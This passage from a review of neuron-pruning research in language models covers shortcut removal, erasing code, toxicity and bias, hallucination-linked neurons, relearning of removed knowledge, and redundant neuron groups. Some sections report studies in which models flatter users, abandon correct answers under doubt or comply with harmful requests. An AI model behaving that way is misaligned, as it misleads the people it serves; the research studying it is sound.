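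*TELL-TALE* (2025) describes a related method that removes whole layers and also raises accuracy on Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The choice of layers became stable only once the validation set had more than 500 examples.

Ali and colleagues measured the gains in the table on separate test questions, so luck in the search can't have created them. Luck should instead make the method erratic, with one set of ten examples leading to a good setting and the next to a useless one. Their appendices contain good evidence against this. Across five random draws of ten BoolQ questions, Llama 3.1 averaged 82.93%, with a standard deviation of only 0.65 points. In one SST-2 search, the unpruned Llama 2 got two of the ten examples wrong, and pruning layer 10 corrected both. On the test set, pruning that layer reduced the error rate from 11.13% to 6.46%, the lowest for any layer.

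If many pruning settings help, a weak search that only avoids the harmful ones could do almost as well as a search that finds the best. When Ali and colleagues varied the share of neurons pruned in Llama 3.1, every share from 10% to 35% gave a BoolQ accuracy between 80.80% and 82.32%, and every share tested improved results on SST-2.

In another experiment that supports the same conclusion, they repeated the procedure using only examples that Llama 3.1 already answered correctly. The unpruned model gets all ten right, so the search can only reject settings that cause new mistakes, not reward settings that fix existing ones. Yet accuracy on BoolQ rose to 85.25%, higher than with random examples, and the gain on SST-2 was the same as before. This fits poorly with the idea that the search works by finding layers where a shortcut causes errors. Using only examples the model got wrong raised BoolQ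 accuracy less, to 79.81%, and lowered SST-2 accuracy from 88.87% without pruning to 87.50%.

Using ten examples may slightly inflate the Llama 2 results. In a test of different numbers of examples, accuracy on both BoolQ and SST-2 peaked at ten. With 20, it fell from 78.12% to 76.23% on BoolQ and from 93.54% to 92.88% on SST-2. If Ali and colleagues chose ten after seeing these test scores, part of the advantage is luck, though most of the gain over the unpruned model would remain.

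### A shortcut or a tilt towards one answer

Pruning could raise accuracy without changing how a model reasons. Suppose half of a set of yes-or-no questions have the answer "yes", and a model is biased towards "no". It gets 95% of the "no" questions right but only 55% of the "yes" questions, for an overall accuracy of 75%. Weakening this bias might change these figures to 85% and 80%, raising overall accuracy to 82.5%. The gain would come entirely from the weaker bias, since the model would have learned nothing about the passages and would still use any shortcuts it used before to read them.

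The scoring method is well suited to finding neurons behind such a bias, because averaging over ten questions favours neurons that contribute to every answer, whatever the question is about. Chen, Dejl and Toni removed neurons of this kind, the "common neurons" for option letters, from their lists. A bias would also explain why so many settings work and why the examples needn't contain any mistakes.

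This is only a hypothesis, and Ali and colleagues did not try two easy ways to test it. One is to report accuracy separately for each answer. The other is to use the same ten examples to subtract a fixed amount from the score of an overused answer and see whether that works as well as pruning.

A better test of the shortcut explanation would use questions on which the shortcut fails. Ali and colleagues took all their test questions from the same benchmark as the ten examples, and for the multilingual task from the same language, so the gains don't support the paper's claim of better "cross-domain performance". They also did not measure what each pruned model lost on other tasks, so a model pruned for film reviews might have become worse at answering exam questions.

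### The random control

Ali and colleagues compared their method with pruning random neurons, which left the accuracy of the three newer models within 0.04 points of the original on every task. They conclude that the choice of neurons is essential. However, they don't explain how they chose the layer and the share of neurons for the random deletions, which makes the control less convincing. If they skipped the search over 256 settings for these deletions, the high-scoring neurons had an advantage unrelated to their scores.

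The random results are also oddly close to the originals. Each question on Balanced COPA is worth 0.2 points, yet random pruning moved Qwen's accuracy from 96.80% to 96.81%. A change that small must be an average over at least 14 runs. An average of many random deletions doesn't show how well the best ones did, whereas the main method keeps only its best deletion.

A fair control would run the same search on randomly ranked neurons, using the same ten questions, and keep the best setting. Repeating this with several random rankings would show how much of the gain comes from the scores and how much from trying 256 deletions. This control matters because *TELL-TALE* shows that removing whole layers can improve accuracy without singling out influential neurons.

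### Gate, up and down weights

In the appendices, Ali and colleagues also compared the three matrices of Llama 3.1's gated layers by applying their method to each in turn.

| Matrix scored and pruned | BoolQ | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.19% | 88.87% |
| Gate | 82.35% | 92.14% |
| Up | 81.84% | 91.02% |
| Down | 79.53% | 90.36% |

They suggest that shortcuts may tend to appear in the gates, which control the flow of information through the layer. But a neuron adds to the running vector a product with one factor from each matrix, so zeroing its part of any one matrix removes its contribution completely. For a given set of neurons, the model's output is therefore exactly the same whichever matrix the program prunes. *Fairness Pruning* (2026) describes a method that zeroes all three parts, which is tidy but doesn't change the output any further.

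Any difference in the table must therefore come from which units the program selected, and even that is hard to explain for the up and down matrices. The program took under five seconds per question to score 458,752 neurons, so it must have scaled many of them together. Multiplying the whole up matrix by α multiplies every activation by α. Multiplying the whole down matrix by α does the same to every value vector. Either way, the layer's output is $\alpha\sum_i a_i v_i$, and neuron *i* gets the score

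$$\int_0^1 a_i v_i\cdot\nabla M\,d\alpha$$

where $\nabla M$ is the gradient of the top logit with respect to the layer's output at that value of α. The two matrices should give identical scores, select identical neurons and reach identical accuracy.

Yet they differ by 2.3 points on BoolQ, more than three times the standard deviation between random draws of examples. One possible reason is that the program treated the 4,096 outputs of the down matrix as its neurons and removed those instead of the intended ones. The gate scores can differ from the other two without any error, because scaling the gate puts α inside the SiLU function. This could make scaling the gates a better way to rank neurons, but it wouldn't mean that the shortcuts are in the gates.

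### Copying neurons

The idea faces a harder test when researchers find the neurons on one task and measure the gain on others. Ali, Wolf and Titov (2026), in *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning through Neuron Pruning*, did this for one specific bad habit. Given the prompt "Dolphin → 2, Beautiful → 5, Octopus →", a model should work out that the numbers count vowels and answer 3. Models often answer 2 or 5 instead, copying a number from the examples. (Ali, Wolf and Titov first released this work in October 2024, before the ten-question method.)

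They generated 400 vowel-counting prompts, each with two worked examples whose answers differed from the prompt's right answer. They used 300 prompts to score neurons by how much each widened the gap between the probabilities of the copied answers and the right answer. They used the other 100 to choose which layer to prune and what share of its neurons to remove, between 1% and 10%. They then tested the pruned model on 18 other tasks without further adjustment.

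This design avoids the main weaknesses of the ten-question method by defining the shortcut in advance, scoring neurons against the right answer, choosing the setting on separate prompts, and testing it on different tasks.

The gains were often large in small models. With two examples in the prompt, GPT-2 Small's accuracy rose from 17% to 55% at naming the next letter of the alphabet, and from 10% to 29% at giving antonyms. OPT-1.3B went from 24% to 83% at converting letters to lower case. Accuracy changed much less on tasks that depended on facts. Pruning didn't improve GPT-2 Small's accuracy at naming the capitals of countries, regardless of the number of examples. This makes sense if pruning helps a model identify the task from the examples, since that can't supply a fact the model hasn't learned.

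The next table shows accuracy with one example in the prompt. "Top-answer score" ranks neurons by their effect on the probability of the model's predicted answer. The ten-question method uses a similar score.

| Model and task | Unpruned | Copying score | Top-answer score | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-350M, antonyms | 20% | 29% | 18% | 20% |
| GPT-2 Small, antonyms | 6% | 19% | 17% | 8% |
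| Bloom-560M, antonyms | 57% | 61% | 55% | 57% |
| OPT-350M, capital letters | 24% | 51% | 30% | 23% |
| GPT-2 Small, capital letters | 24% | 53% | 37% | 34% |
| Bloom-560M, capital letters | 76% | 81% | 77% | 76% |

Randomly pruning the same share of neurons usually had no effect, though it raised GPT-2 Small's accuracy by ten points on one task. The copying score, which compares the wrong answer with the right one, identified the neurons behind the copying habit much better than the top-answer score, which measures influence on the model's own answer. Pruning by the top-answer score lowered accuracy on antonyms in two of the three models.

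Fine-tuning on the vowel-counting prompts also failed to improve accuracy on other tasks. Across four grammar tasks with two examples in the prompt, Bloom-560M scored 41% after fine-tuning, compared with 42% originally and 53% after pruning. This is one of the better arguments for pruning, because both methods used the same narrow task and only pruning helped with the others.

The evidence that the neurons specifically cause copying is mixed. On an object-counting task, between 10% and 24% of Llama 3 8B's errors were copies, depending on the number of examples. Pruning cut this to between 4% and 15%. But on tests that require exact copying, the Llama models did slightly better after pruning. If the neurons promoted copying in general, these scores should have fallen. The neurons may encourage copying mainly when the model is unsure what to do, as Ali, Wolf and Titov suggest, or they may interfere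 with reading the examples in some broader way.

The benefit was smaller for larger models and longer prompts. On the same grammar tasks, Llama 3 8B improved from 68% to 73% with one example and from 89% to 90% with four. Pruning also raised its perplexity on ordinary text by 12%, compared with less than 2% for the nine other models checked, although its scores on exam questions barely changed. The largest models in the study had 8 billion weights, so the results provide little evidence about the much larger models now in use.

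### Words that predict the label for the wrong reason

Sun, Tan and colleagues come closer to testing whether removing shortcuts helps on unfamiliar data. Their method, MacU, described in *Unlearning the Spurious Correlations for Improving Generalization of Language Models*, targets spurious links between words and labels. In one of their examples, BERT labelled the film-review phrase "unflinchingly bleak and desperate" as positive, apparently because it associated "unflinchingly" with praise.

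The researchers first used ChatGPT to list words that justify each label, such as "beautiful" for a positive review, and had people remove mistakes. They counted words that point to a different label, or to none, such as "where" and "she", as spurious. They then recorded which words the model paid most attention to and measured the overlap with the spurious list. A neuron scores highly if this overlap changes a lot as its weights rise from zero to their actual values. Repeating the search with the list of justified words finds neurons that support valid links between words and labels.

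Some neurons appeared in both searches, so deleting every neuron found in the spurious search would also remove useful associations. MacU sets to zero only the neurons that appear in the spurious search but not the other. For the shared neurons, an optimiser tries many combinations of new values and moves towards those that increase attention to justified words and reduce attention to spurious ones.

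For each task, Sun and colleagues trained BERT on one data source, applied MacU, and tested the resulting model on other sources. The table shows the main results, where NLI means inference between sentences.

| Test data | Number of examples | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, same source as training | 1,818 | 90.30% | 90.52% |
| Yelp business reviews | 5,166 | 86.51% | 87.71% |
| IMDB film reviews | 487 | 84.01% | 87.68% |
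| Human-CAD, altered reviews | 487 | 74.13% | 80.17% |
| Contrast, designed to expose shortcuts | 487 | 70.94% | 75.42% |
| SNLI, same source as training | 4,801 | 84.37% | 84.76% |
| MNLI, a wider range of texts | 9,909 | 61.85% | 65.27% |

One would expect this pattern from removing shortcuts, since accuracy hardly changes on the source where the shortcuts work and rises more on data where they are likely to fail. The IMDB gain is only 18 more reviews classified correctly, but the MNLI gain is about 340 sentence pairs and much harder to dismiss. Larger models had less room to improve. LLaMA-2-7B's average over the five sentiment sets rose from 94.25% to 94.87%, and its accuracy on Contrast fell slightly.

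It is unclear how much of this is due to pruning. When Sun and colleagues simply zeroed every neuron from the spurious search, BERT's accuracy fell to 89.46% on SST-2 and 83.20% on SNLI, below the unmodified model. They report this comparison only for the same-source data, where removing a working shortcut could be expected to lower accuracy, so zeroing alone might still have helped on other data.

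The gains may also come from the optimiser, which draws on thousands of words that people have checked, information the original model didn't have in that form. Sun and colleagues did not run the optimiser on randomly chosen neurons. FiNE's results on random neurons, described in the previous section, show that a good optimiser can succeed with almost any neurons, so the gains don't establish that the located neurons hold the spurious links. Their direct check was also inconclusive, because zeroing the neurons reduced the model's attention to spurious words on both tasks, but amplifying them increased it on only one.

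### When there is nothing to fall back on

Researchers had tried the idea well before this work. In *Understanding and Analyzing Model Robustness and Knowledge-Transfer in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, Saxena (2020) expected that deleting the most activated neurons would remove overly specialised knowledge and help a translation system generalise. The system was a small recurrent network with 512 neurons, an older design than the transformer. It learned to reproduce English sentences, then to translate them into German, French and Spanish in turn.

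Before each new language, Saxena zeroed the weights of the neurons with the highest total activation. The scores below are BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a reference translation from 0 to 1.

| Neurons pruned before each language | German | French | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.213 | 0.206 | 0.231 |
| 5 most activated | 0.192 | 0.192 | 0.181 |
| 25 most activated | 0.192 | 0.215 | 0.146 |
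| 51 most activated | 0.110 | 0.096 | 0.045 |
| 51 least activated | 0.199 | 0.173 | 0.143 |

Pruning the most activated neurons lowered eight of the nine scores, and by the last language the heaviest pruning had destroyed most of the system's ability. Removing the same number of the least activated neurons did much less harm. Saxena measured activations on the test sentences themselves, which should have favoured the pruned networks if it had any effect.

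The experiment tests the assumption that the prominent mechanism masks a better one. A network with 512 neurons and 40,000 training sentences per language probably had no better mechanism. The result doesn't refute the later methods, because total activation is a crude way to choose neurons, and the network had only one layer, so Saxena did not search for a layer where deletion would help.

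## Pruning to remove unwanted behaviour or knowledge

Removing an ability is in one way easier than raising accuracy. The model only has to get much worse at one thing, such as writing computer code or producing insults, and stay the same at everything else, so it doesn't need a better mechanism to use instead. Researchers have achieved large drops in targeted abilities while only modestly harming others. Making the removal last is harder, because brief retraining often restores the ability.

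### Scoring each neuron on two datasets

A search that uses only examples of code will also find neurons that the model needs for every other kind of text. Dai and colleagues took this risk when they erased relations from BERT, because they ranked neurons on the target facts alone. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, instead compared each neuron's activity on text to forget and text to keep. They measured a neuron's importance on a dataset *D* by its average absolute activation, and scored it by the ratio

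$$\text{score}_i = \frac{I_i(D_{\text{forget}})}{I_i(D_{\text{keep}})+\epsilon}, \qquad I_i(D)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d\in D}|a_i(d)|$$

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. They pruned the top-scoring 2% of neurons, scored the rest again in the pruned model, and repeated this until none were left, testing the model at every step. Rescoring worked slightly better than pruning everything at once, perhaps because other neurons take over some of the work of those already gone.

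A neuron with an average activation of 0.6 on code and 0.2 on other text scores about 3, while one that averages 2 on both scores about 1. Unlike raw activation, the ratio therefore doesn't favour neurons that respond to almost any text. But a neuron that averages 0.006 on code and 0.001 on other text scores nearly 6 if ε is tiny, although removing it would change almost nothing. A larger ε moves such neurons down the list.

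In the main test, the text to forget was code from GitHub and the text to keep was a general collection with most of the code filtered out. In OPT-6.7B, a model from Meta, pruning could reduce the accuracy of next-token predictions on code by about 35% of its original value while reducing accuracy on general text by 5%. When accuracy on code fell by 80%, accuracy on general text fell by about 20%. Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from ordinary text, as one would expect if the languages share neurons.

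These figures don't show what the model forgot. Many tokens in a program are brackets, indentation or repeated names, so accuracy could fall because the model can no longer handle the format. Pochinkov and Schoots leave open whether pruning removed knowledge of programming or only the ability to process text that looks like code.

They also pruned individual units of the attention layers. The table shows the largest gap, in percentage points, between the fall in accuracy on code and the fall on general text.

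| Model | MLP neurons pruned | Attention neurons pruned |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 59.6 | 28.4 |
| RoBERTa-355M | 58.3 | 41.5 |
| Galactica-1.3B | 52.4 | 41.7 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 46.2 | 46.6 |

MLP neurons separated the two abilities better in three models and about equally well in Pythia. Pochinkov and Schoots suggest that dropout, which switches off random units during training, makes MLP neurons more specialised. Pythia is the only one of the four models trained without it, which fits this explanation, but the models differ in many other ways too.

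The same method reduced toxic output. In GPT-2 Large, pruning 6.5% of the attention neurons lowered the share of toxic comments from 3.5% to 0.3%, while perplexity rose from 18.0 to 18.5. In Llama-2-7B, pruning 0.5% of both kinds of neuron lowered the share from 1.5% to zero, and accuracy on exam questions fell from 33.6% to 33.0%. Both models produced few toxic comments before pruning, so the tests are weak evidence of how well the method would work on models with a serious toxicity problem.

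### Neurons that react to a demographic term

Social bias is harder to capture in two datasets, because biased and unbiased text can be about the same people and situations. In *Fairness Pruning*, Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López used pairs of prompts that differ in a single term, such as "The [Christian/Muslim] was applying for the job. The interviewer thought". Their English set has 70 pairs covering age, gender, physical appearance, race and religion. A neuron's score for one of these categories is

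$$\text{BiasScore}_i=\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\left|\bar a_i(p_1)-\bar a_i(p_2)\right|$$

where *P* is the number of pairs, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two versions of a prompt, and $\bar a_i$ is the neuron's average activation over the prompt's tokens.

They zeroed between one and 40 of the top neurons in Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Salamandra-2B, which was trained on a large amount of Spanish. They then tested the models on BBQ, a multiple-choice benchmark. Its ambiguous questions give too little information to choose between two people, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. The bias score on these questions is the number of stereotyped answers minus the number of anti-stereotyped ones, divided by the total number of questions. The table gives the scores for religion in English.

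| Model | Neurons zeroed | Bias, ambiguous questions | Bias, questions with enough information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | None | 5.33% | 3.74% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 5 | 3.67% | 4.63% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40 | 6.67% | 6.62% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 6.00% | 3.84% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5 | 6.67% | 4.00% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20 | 1.50% | −1.67% |

Pruning 20 neurons removed most of the measured bias in the larger model and even reversed it on one kind of question. In the smaller model, pruning 40 neurons made the bias worse. Martra and colleagues attribute this to the absolute value in their score, which measures how strongly a neuron reacts to the change of term but not which way it pushes the answer. The neurons chosen for pruning therefore include some that amplify a stereotype and some that restrain it.

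Their text samples show the same mixed results. In one of Llama-3.2-1B's original continuations, a police officer threatened to shoot a Black man. After they zeroed five neurons for race, the officer asked to search him instead. But the edited model also wrote that a Latino family's neighbours "started to hate them", although the original continuation had no such hostility.

Some of the changes may be noise. BBQ has 600 ambiguous questions about religion, so the fall from 6.00% to 1.50% means the surplus of stereotyped answers went from 36 to 9. As few as 14 changed answers could account for that fall, and as few as four could account for the increase in the smaller model. The experiments didn't include a comparison with random neurons, which would have helped.

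Across five standard tests of general ability, the pruned versions of Llama-3.2-1B kept an average of 99.49% of the original performance. However, the researchers ran these tests only on models with five or 20 neurons removed, and not on the Llama-3.2-3B version with the large drop in religious bias.

They propose using prompt pairs in which one version is known to produce the biased response, so that each neuron's score would have a sign. The sign of a change in activation still doesn't determine its effect on the answer, because that effect also depends on the neuron's value vector. Attribution scores avoid this problem by measuring the effect on a chosen word. According to *Fairness Pruning*, Voria and colleagues applied the method of Dai and colleagues to stereotypes in BERT and found one to three neurons per stereotyped relation. Zeroing these neurons made BERT consistently less confident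 in the stereotyped completion.

Pruning that works on one set of prompts may not work on others. *Breaking Down Bias*, a study of racial bias, reports that pruning neurons generally worked better than pruning whole attention heads. But pruning aimed at bias in financial decisions did little to reduce bias in commercial transactions, which suggests that much of the bias depends on context and isn't produced by a single set of neurons.

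### Neurons that predict false answers

A hallucination is a fluent answer that is false or unsupported. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons whose activity distinguishes such answers from correct ones. They asked each model each trivia question ten times and kept 1,000 questions that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. For each answer, they measured the length of the vector each neuron added, relative to that of the layer's whole output.

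They then trained a classifier to recognise false answers from these measurements, with a penalty that drove the weights of most neurons to exactly zero. The "H-neurons" are those left with a positive weight, which contribute more when the answer is false. They made up between 0.01 and 0.35 of every thousand neurons in the six models tested. Mistral-7B had roughly 160 of them and Llama-3.1-8B had about nine.

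The classifiers were right 70% to 84% of the time on new trivia answers, half of which were false. Classifiers that used the same number of random neurons were right 56% to 68% of the time. The original classifiers also worked on biomedical questions. Most did well on questions about invented things, such as a medicine that doesn't exist, but the one for Llama-3.1-8B was right only 43% of the time, worse than the classifier that used random neurons.

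Gao and colleagues multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3 to find out what the neurons do. Higher factors generally made the models more likely to accept a false premise, follow a misleading passage, abandon a correct answer when the user expressed doubt, and comply with a harmful request. The researchers concluded that the neurons encode "over-compliance", a tendency to give users what they seem to want even when the result is false or unsafe.

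The effect was modest, with compliance rising by an average of about three percentage points per unit of scaling in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones. If the same slope holds for scaling factors between 0 and 1, switching the neurons off would lower compliance by only two or three points. The four tests count only unwanted compliance, so a model that ignored every passage and rejected every request would score very well. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that simply suppressing the neurons is not enough, because a useful intervention must also keep the model helpful.

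Later work gives little reason to expect that pruning these neurons would make answers more accurate. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, repeated the search in five models and six fields, including law, finance and computer code. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random false answer above a random correct one, so guessing gives 0.5. Classifiers averaged 0.783 within a field but only 0.563 when applied to another field. Part of this drop may come from the task format, because some tasks were classification exercises in which any wrong label counted as a hallucination.

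The two researchers also zeroed the neurons in three of the models. The rate of false answers within a field rose by 0.19 percentage points, which could be due to chance, and tripling the activations had just as little effect. A neuron's activity can predict an error without causing it.

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) found in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* that zeroing nine H-neurons in Gemma 3 4B lowered its accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%. Zeroing random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, so the choice of neurons accounted for less than half of the drop. Their significance test compared the pruned model only with the original, not with the random control. They also scored refusals as wrong answers, so if the neurons encourage a model to answer whether or not it knows, some of the lost accuracy may reflect a welcome increase in refusals.

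Their most useful result for pruning is that 19 of the 22 H-neurons they found across three sets of questions had activations that correlated strongly (above 0.7) with those of at least one neuron left off the list. When several neurons carry nearly the same signal, the classifier's penalty tends to keep one and drop the others more or less arbitrarily. This doesn't harm detection, but it makes the list a poor guide to pruning, because removing the listed neurons leaves their near-duplicates in the model.

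Pruning is the wrong operation for some faults. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) identified ten neurons in Qwen3-4B that seem to restrain its tendency to go along with users. Doubling their activations raised the model's correction rate for false premises from 44% to 72% on 50 new prompts. A search for neurons associated with this tendency would have found them, but pruning them would probably have made it worse.

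### Whether pruned concepts return

A company that prunes a model may later train it further, and anyone can retrain a model whose weights are public. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, tested how retraining affects pruned models. They trained small models to label names of people, places and organisations in news text. They then zeroed the half of all neurons whose responses differed most between place names and other words, and retrained the models on the same task.

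The table shows F1 scores for all types of name. F1 combines the share of labels that are right with the share of names found, and 1 is perfect. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Stage | DistilBERT, place neurons pruned | DistilGPT2, place neurons pruned | DistilGPT2, random neurons pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After pruning | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
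| After 2 epochs | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| After 8 epochs | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

After pruning, DistilBERT recovered almost completely within two epochs of retraining. Neurons strongly tied to place names had been most common in the last layer, but after retraining they were most common two layers earlier. The neurons that took over the concept had often responded to related words before. One that used to respond to "Bronze" and "Egyptian" later responded to "Maltese" and "Malaysian" as well. Anyone checking whether a concept has returned therefore has to search the whole model again, not just the old location.

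The experiment is weaker evidence that the knowledge survived the pruning, because the retraining data contained thousands of labelled place names and so taught the concept directly. The models had also needed only three epochs to learn the task originally, so their recovery in two epochs is less striking.

The pruning was not selective either. DistilBERT's F1 score fell by 95% for place names and 96% overall, and in DistilGPT2, removing random neurons did more damage than removing the supposed place neurons. The result shows that a model can rebuild an ability after losing half its neurons, but the outcome might differ if the removal were more precise.

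Whether a pruned neuron can itself recover depends on which of its weights are zero. If someone zeroes only the value vector, the neuron still has an activation. The gradient for its value vector is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_i}=a_i\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial y}$$

where *L* is the training loss and *y* is the layer's output. This is usually not zero, so further training can give the neuron a new value vector. In a gated layer without constant terms, zeroing the neuron's gate, up and down weights together makes all its gradients zero, and ordinary training can't revive it. The method in *Fairness Pruning* zeroes all three, which gives it an advantage if someone trains the model again, although other neurons can still take over.

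Exact zeros can also reveal where the removed weights were. *Roots Beneath the Cut* (2026) describes an attack on pruned image generators that uses these locations to reconstruct part of what was removed. The attack raised average accuracy on the erased concepts from 8% to 54% without any data or training.

### Telling hidden knowledge from erased knowledge

A better test is to retrain the model on one part of the forgotten material and then question it about another part. If the model also recovers the part it wasn't retrained on, it had probably kept that knowledge in some form. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) applied this test to Llama 3.2 3B after five widely used methods of unlearning, which means training a model to lose chosen knowledge. After retraining on 10% or 30% of the forgotten facts, the model recovered much of the rest.

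*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that forgotten content can return after training on harmless text that doesn't contain it. A model that had never seen the content would probably not produce it after the same training.

Confining the change to selected parts of the model may slow the recovery of removed knowledge without preventing it. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) compares a localised method with one that changes weights throughout the model, on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology. After 100 steps of retraining on 100 examples, accuracy was 58.4% for the localised method and 64.5% for the other. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, so both models could still answer many of the questions.

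None of the methods tested in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) withstood retraining, although applying the same weight change again restored some of the effect. This is practical for a company that controls its model and can repeat the removal after each update, but it can't stop other people who have the weights from retraining the model themselves.

All four studies concern unlearning by training or by calculated changes to the weights, so they are only indirect evidence about pruning neurons. Pochinkov and Schoots expected pruning to erase behaviour more thoroughly than other methods, but they didn't test relearning because retraining large models is expensive. Their expectation is reasonable for the pruned neurons but much less certain for the ability as a whole, which may also depend on neurons that scored too low to be pruned.

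### Training a model so that knowledge can be removed

Developers can decide before training where a model should store certain knowledge, rather than search for it afterwards when it may be spread over many neurons. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, did this with Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), an improved version of gradient routing. They trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to make its knowledge of biology removable.

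In each block of the model, the researchers reserved 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons and one of the 32 attention heads for biology. Training on articles labelled as biology updated only the reserved weights. For a tenth of the other articles, they switched the reserved weights off so that the rest of the model learned to work without them. Training on the remaining articles updated the whole model as usual. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero.

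They then retrained the model on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as a model trained normally on all of Wikipedia. For comparison, they did the same with models whose original training data excluded biology articles (weak filtering) or also excluded medicine, chemistry and environmental science (strict filtering). They also tested RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts a trained model's internal vectors on the target subject.

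| Method | Retraining steps to recover | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filtering | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filtering | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

The model trained with SGTM took seven times as long to recover as the one treated with RMU, and as long as a model that had never seen articles on biology or the related subjects. This slow recovery is far better evidence that the knowledge was actually removed than a low score immediately after pruning. The small advantage over weak filtering is less meaningful, because SGTM also left the model slightly worse at general text. Shilov and colleagues found that a weakly filtered model that was equally good at general text recovered at much the same rate as the SGTM model in the later stages.

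SGTM's main advantage over filtering is that it tolerates labelling mistakes. The researchers tested this with a smaller model trained on English and Spanish stories, treating Spanish as the knowledge to remove. In one run they left 20% of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After pruning, the model was about as good at Spanish as a normal model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. Once the labelled examples had made the reserved weights useful for Spanish, the unlabelled Spanish text mostly changed those weights too.

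The method needed about 5% more computing to reach the same performance on general text. The experiments used models that were tiny by current standards, and measured how well they predicted text, not whether they could answer dangerous questions. Even if the information were completely removed from a model, someone could still supply it in a prompt.

Later projects have extended the idea. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a model with several removable modules, each for a different kind of knowledge, so that a developer can give different users different abilities. The model performs nearly as well as five separate models trained on filtered data. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), researchers routed unwanted behaviour into small sets of extra weights attached to finished models, then removed those weights. They worked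 with models of up to 32 billion weights, compared with at most 5 billion in earlier work.

Adding removable weights to a finished model is a good way to contain what it learns next, but moving knowledge it already has into those weights is harder. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes an attempt to do this in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of many parallel MLP networks, or experts. The researchers added new experts to hold hazardous knowledge and later removed them. When they only restricted which weights the hazardous text could change, their measure of the remaining hazardous knowledge was 68.4%, because the original experts kept what they had already learned. Extra training steps designed to make the original experts forget, and to direct hazardous text to the new ones, lowered it only to 64.3%.

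## Making models withstand altered or hostile inputs

Backup neurons make knowledge hard to delete, but they can also help a model handle altered inputs. If two groups of neurons can each produce "Dublin", a misspelled question that fails to activate one group may still activate the other. Pruning one group could remove this protection without lowering accuracy on correctly spelled questions.

### Groups of neurons that can stand in for each other

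*Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) introduced the term "degenerate knowledge neurons" for neurons whose functions partly overlap. The word "degenerate" comes from biology, where degenerate structures can do the same job while each also does other things, unlike redundant structures, which are duplicates. Deleting a group of degenerate neurons may therefore impair other abilities even if the model still recalls the shared fact.

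Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Cracking Factual Knowledge*, gave the idea a precise definition. (The same group showed that knowledge neurons often change with the wording of a question.) They start with all the knowledge neurons for a fact and look for groups $B_1, \dots, B_s$ among them such that, for every group,

$$P(\text{all groups active}) \approx P(\text{only } B_i \text{ active}) \gg P(\text{no group active})$$

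where *P* is the probability of the right answer. Any one group is enough to produce the fact, and without all of them the model can't produce it reliably.

The second half of the definition concerns structure. Chen and colleagues assume that strongly connected neurons tend to work together, so they define a distance between neurons. If a weight *w* connects two neurons in neighbouring layers, their distance is $1/|w|$. For neurons in layers further apart, the distance is the length of the shortest route through the fact's other knowledge neurons. Neurons in the same layer are infinitely far apart, because information passes between layers, not within them.

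Their method, neuronal topology clustering, then works as follows.

1. Set a distance threshold to zero, so that every neuron stands alone.
2. Raise the threshold gradually, joining neurons or clusters once the distance between them falls below it.
3. Record how long each cluster lasts, from the threshold at which it forms to the one at which it merges with something else.
4. Keep the clusters that last more than half as long as the longest-lasting one.
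5. Of these, keep only the ones that give the right answer a probability of at least 30% when active.

Suppose neurons A and B join at a threshold of 1, C joins them at 2, D and E join at 3, and the two clusters merge at 6. The cluster AB lasts for 1 unit, ABC for 4 and DE for 3. The cut-off is 2, so ABC and DE go on to the probability test.

The structural half is weaker. A transformer has no single weight between a neuron in one MLP layer and a neuron in the next, because the first neuron adds its value vector to the running vector and the second reads from the result. The natural substitute is the dot product of the first neuron's value vector and the second's key, but Chen and colleagues don't define the weight they use. The running vector also links distant layers directly, which the shortest-route rule doesn't account for. Because the distance uses the absolute value of *w*, a neuron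 that strongly inhibits another counts as close to it.

### Is one group enough?

The researchers tested the groups by suppressing them one after another in GPT-2 and LLaMA2-7B, using facts tied to particular dates, such as which team a footballer played for. The 2024 version of the paper by Chen, Cao and colleagues reports the average drop in the correct answer's probability for GPT-2, compared with three general-purpose clustering methods.

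| Clustering method | Fall with some groups suppressed | Fall with all groups suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Neuronal topology clustering | 9.3% | 55.6% |
| K-means | 34.4% | 38.9% |
| DBSCAN | 23.9% | 34.7% |
| Hierarchical | 20.8% | 30.8% |

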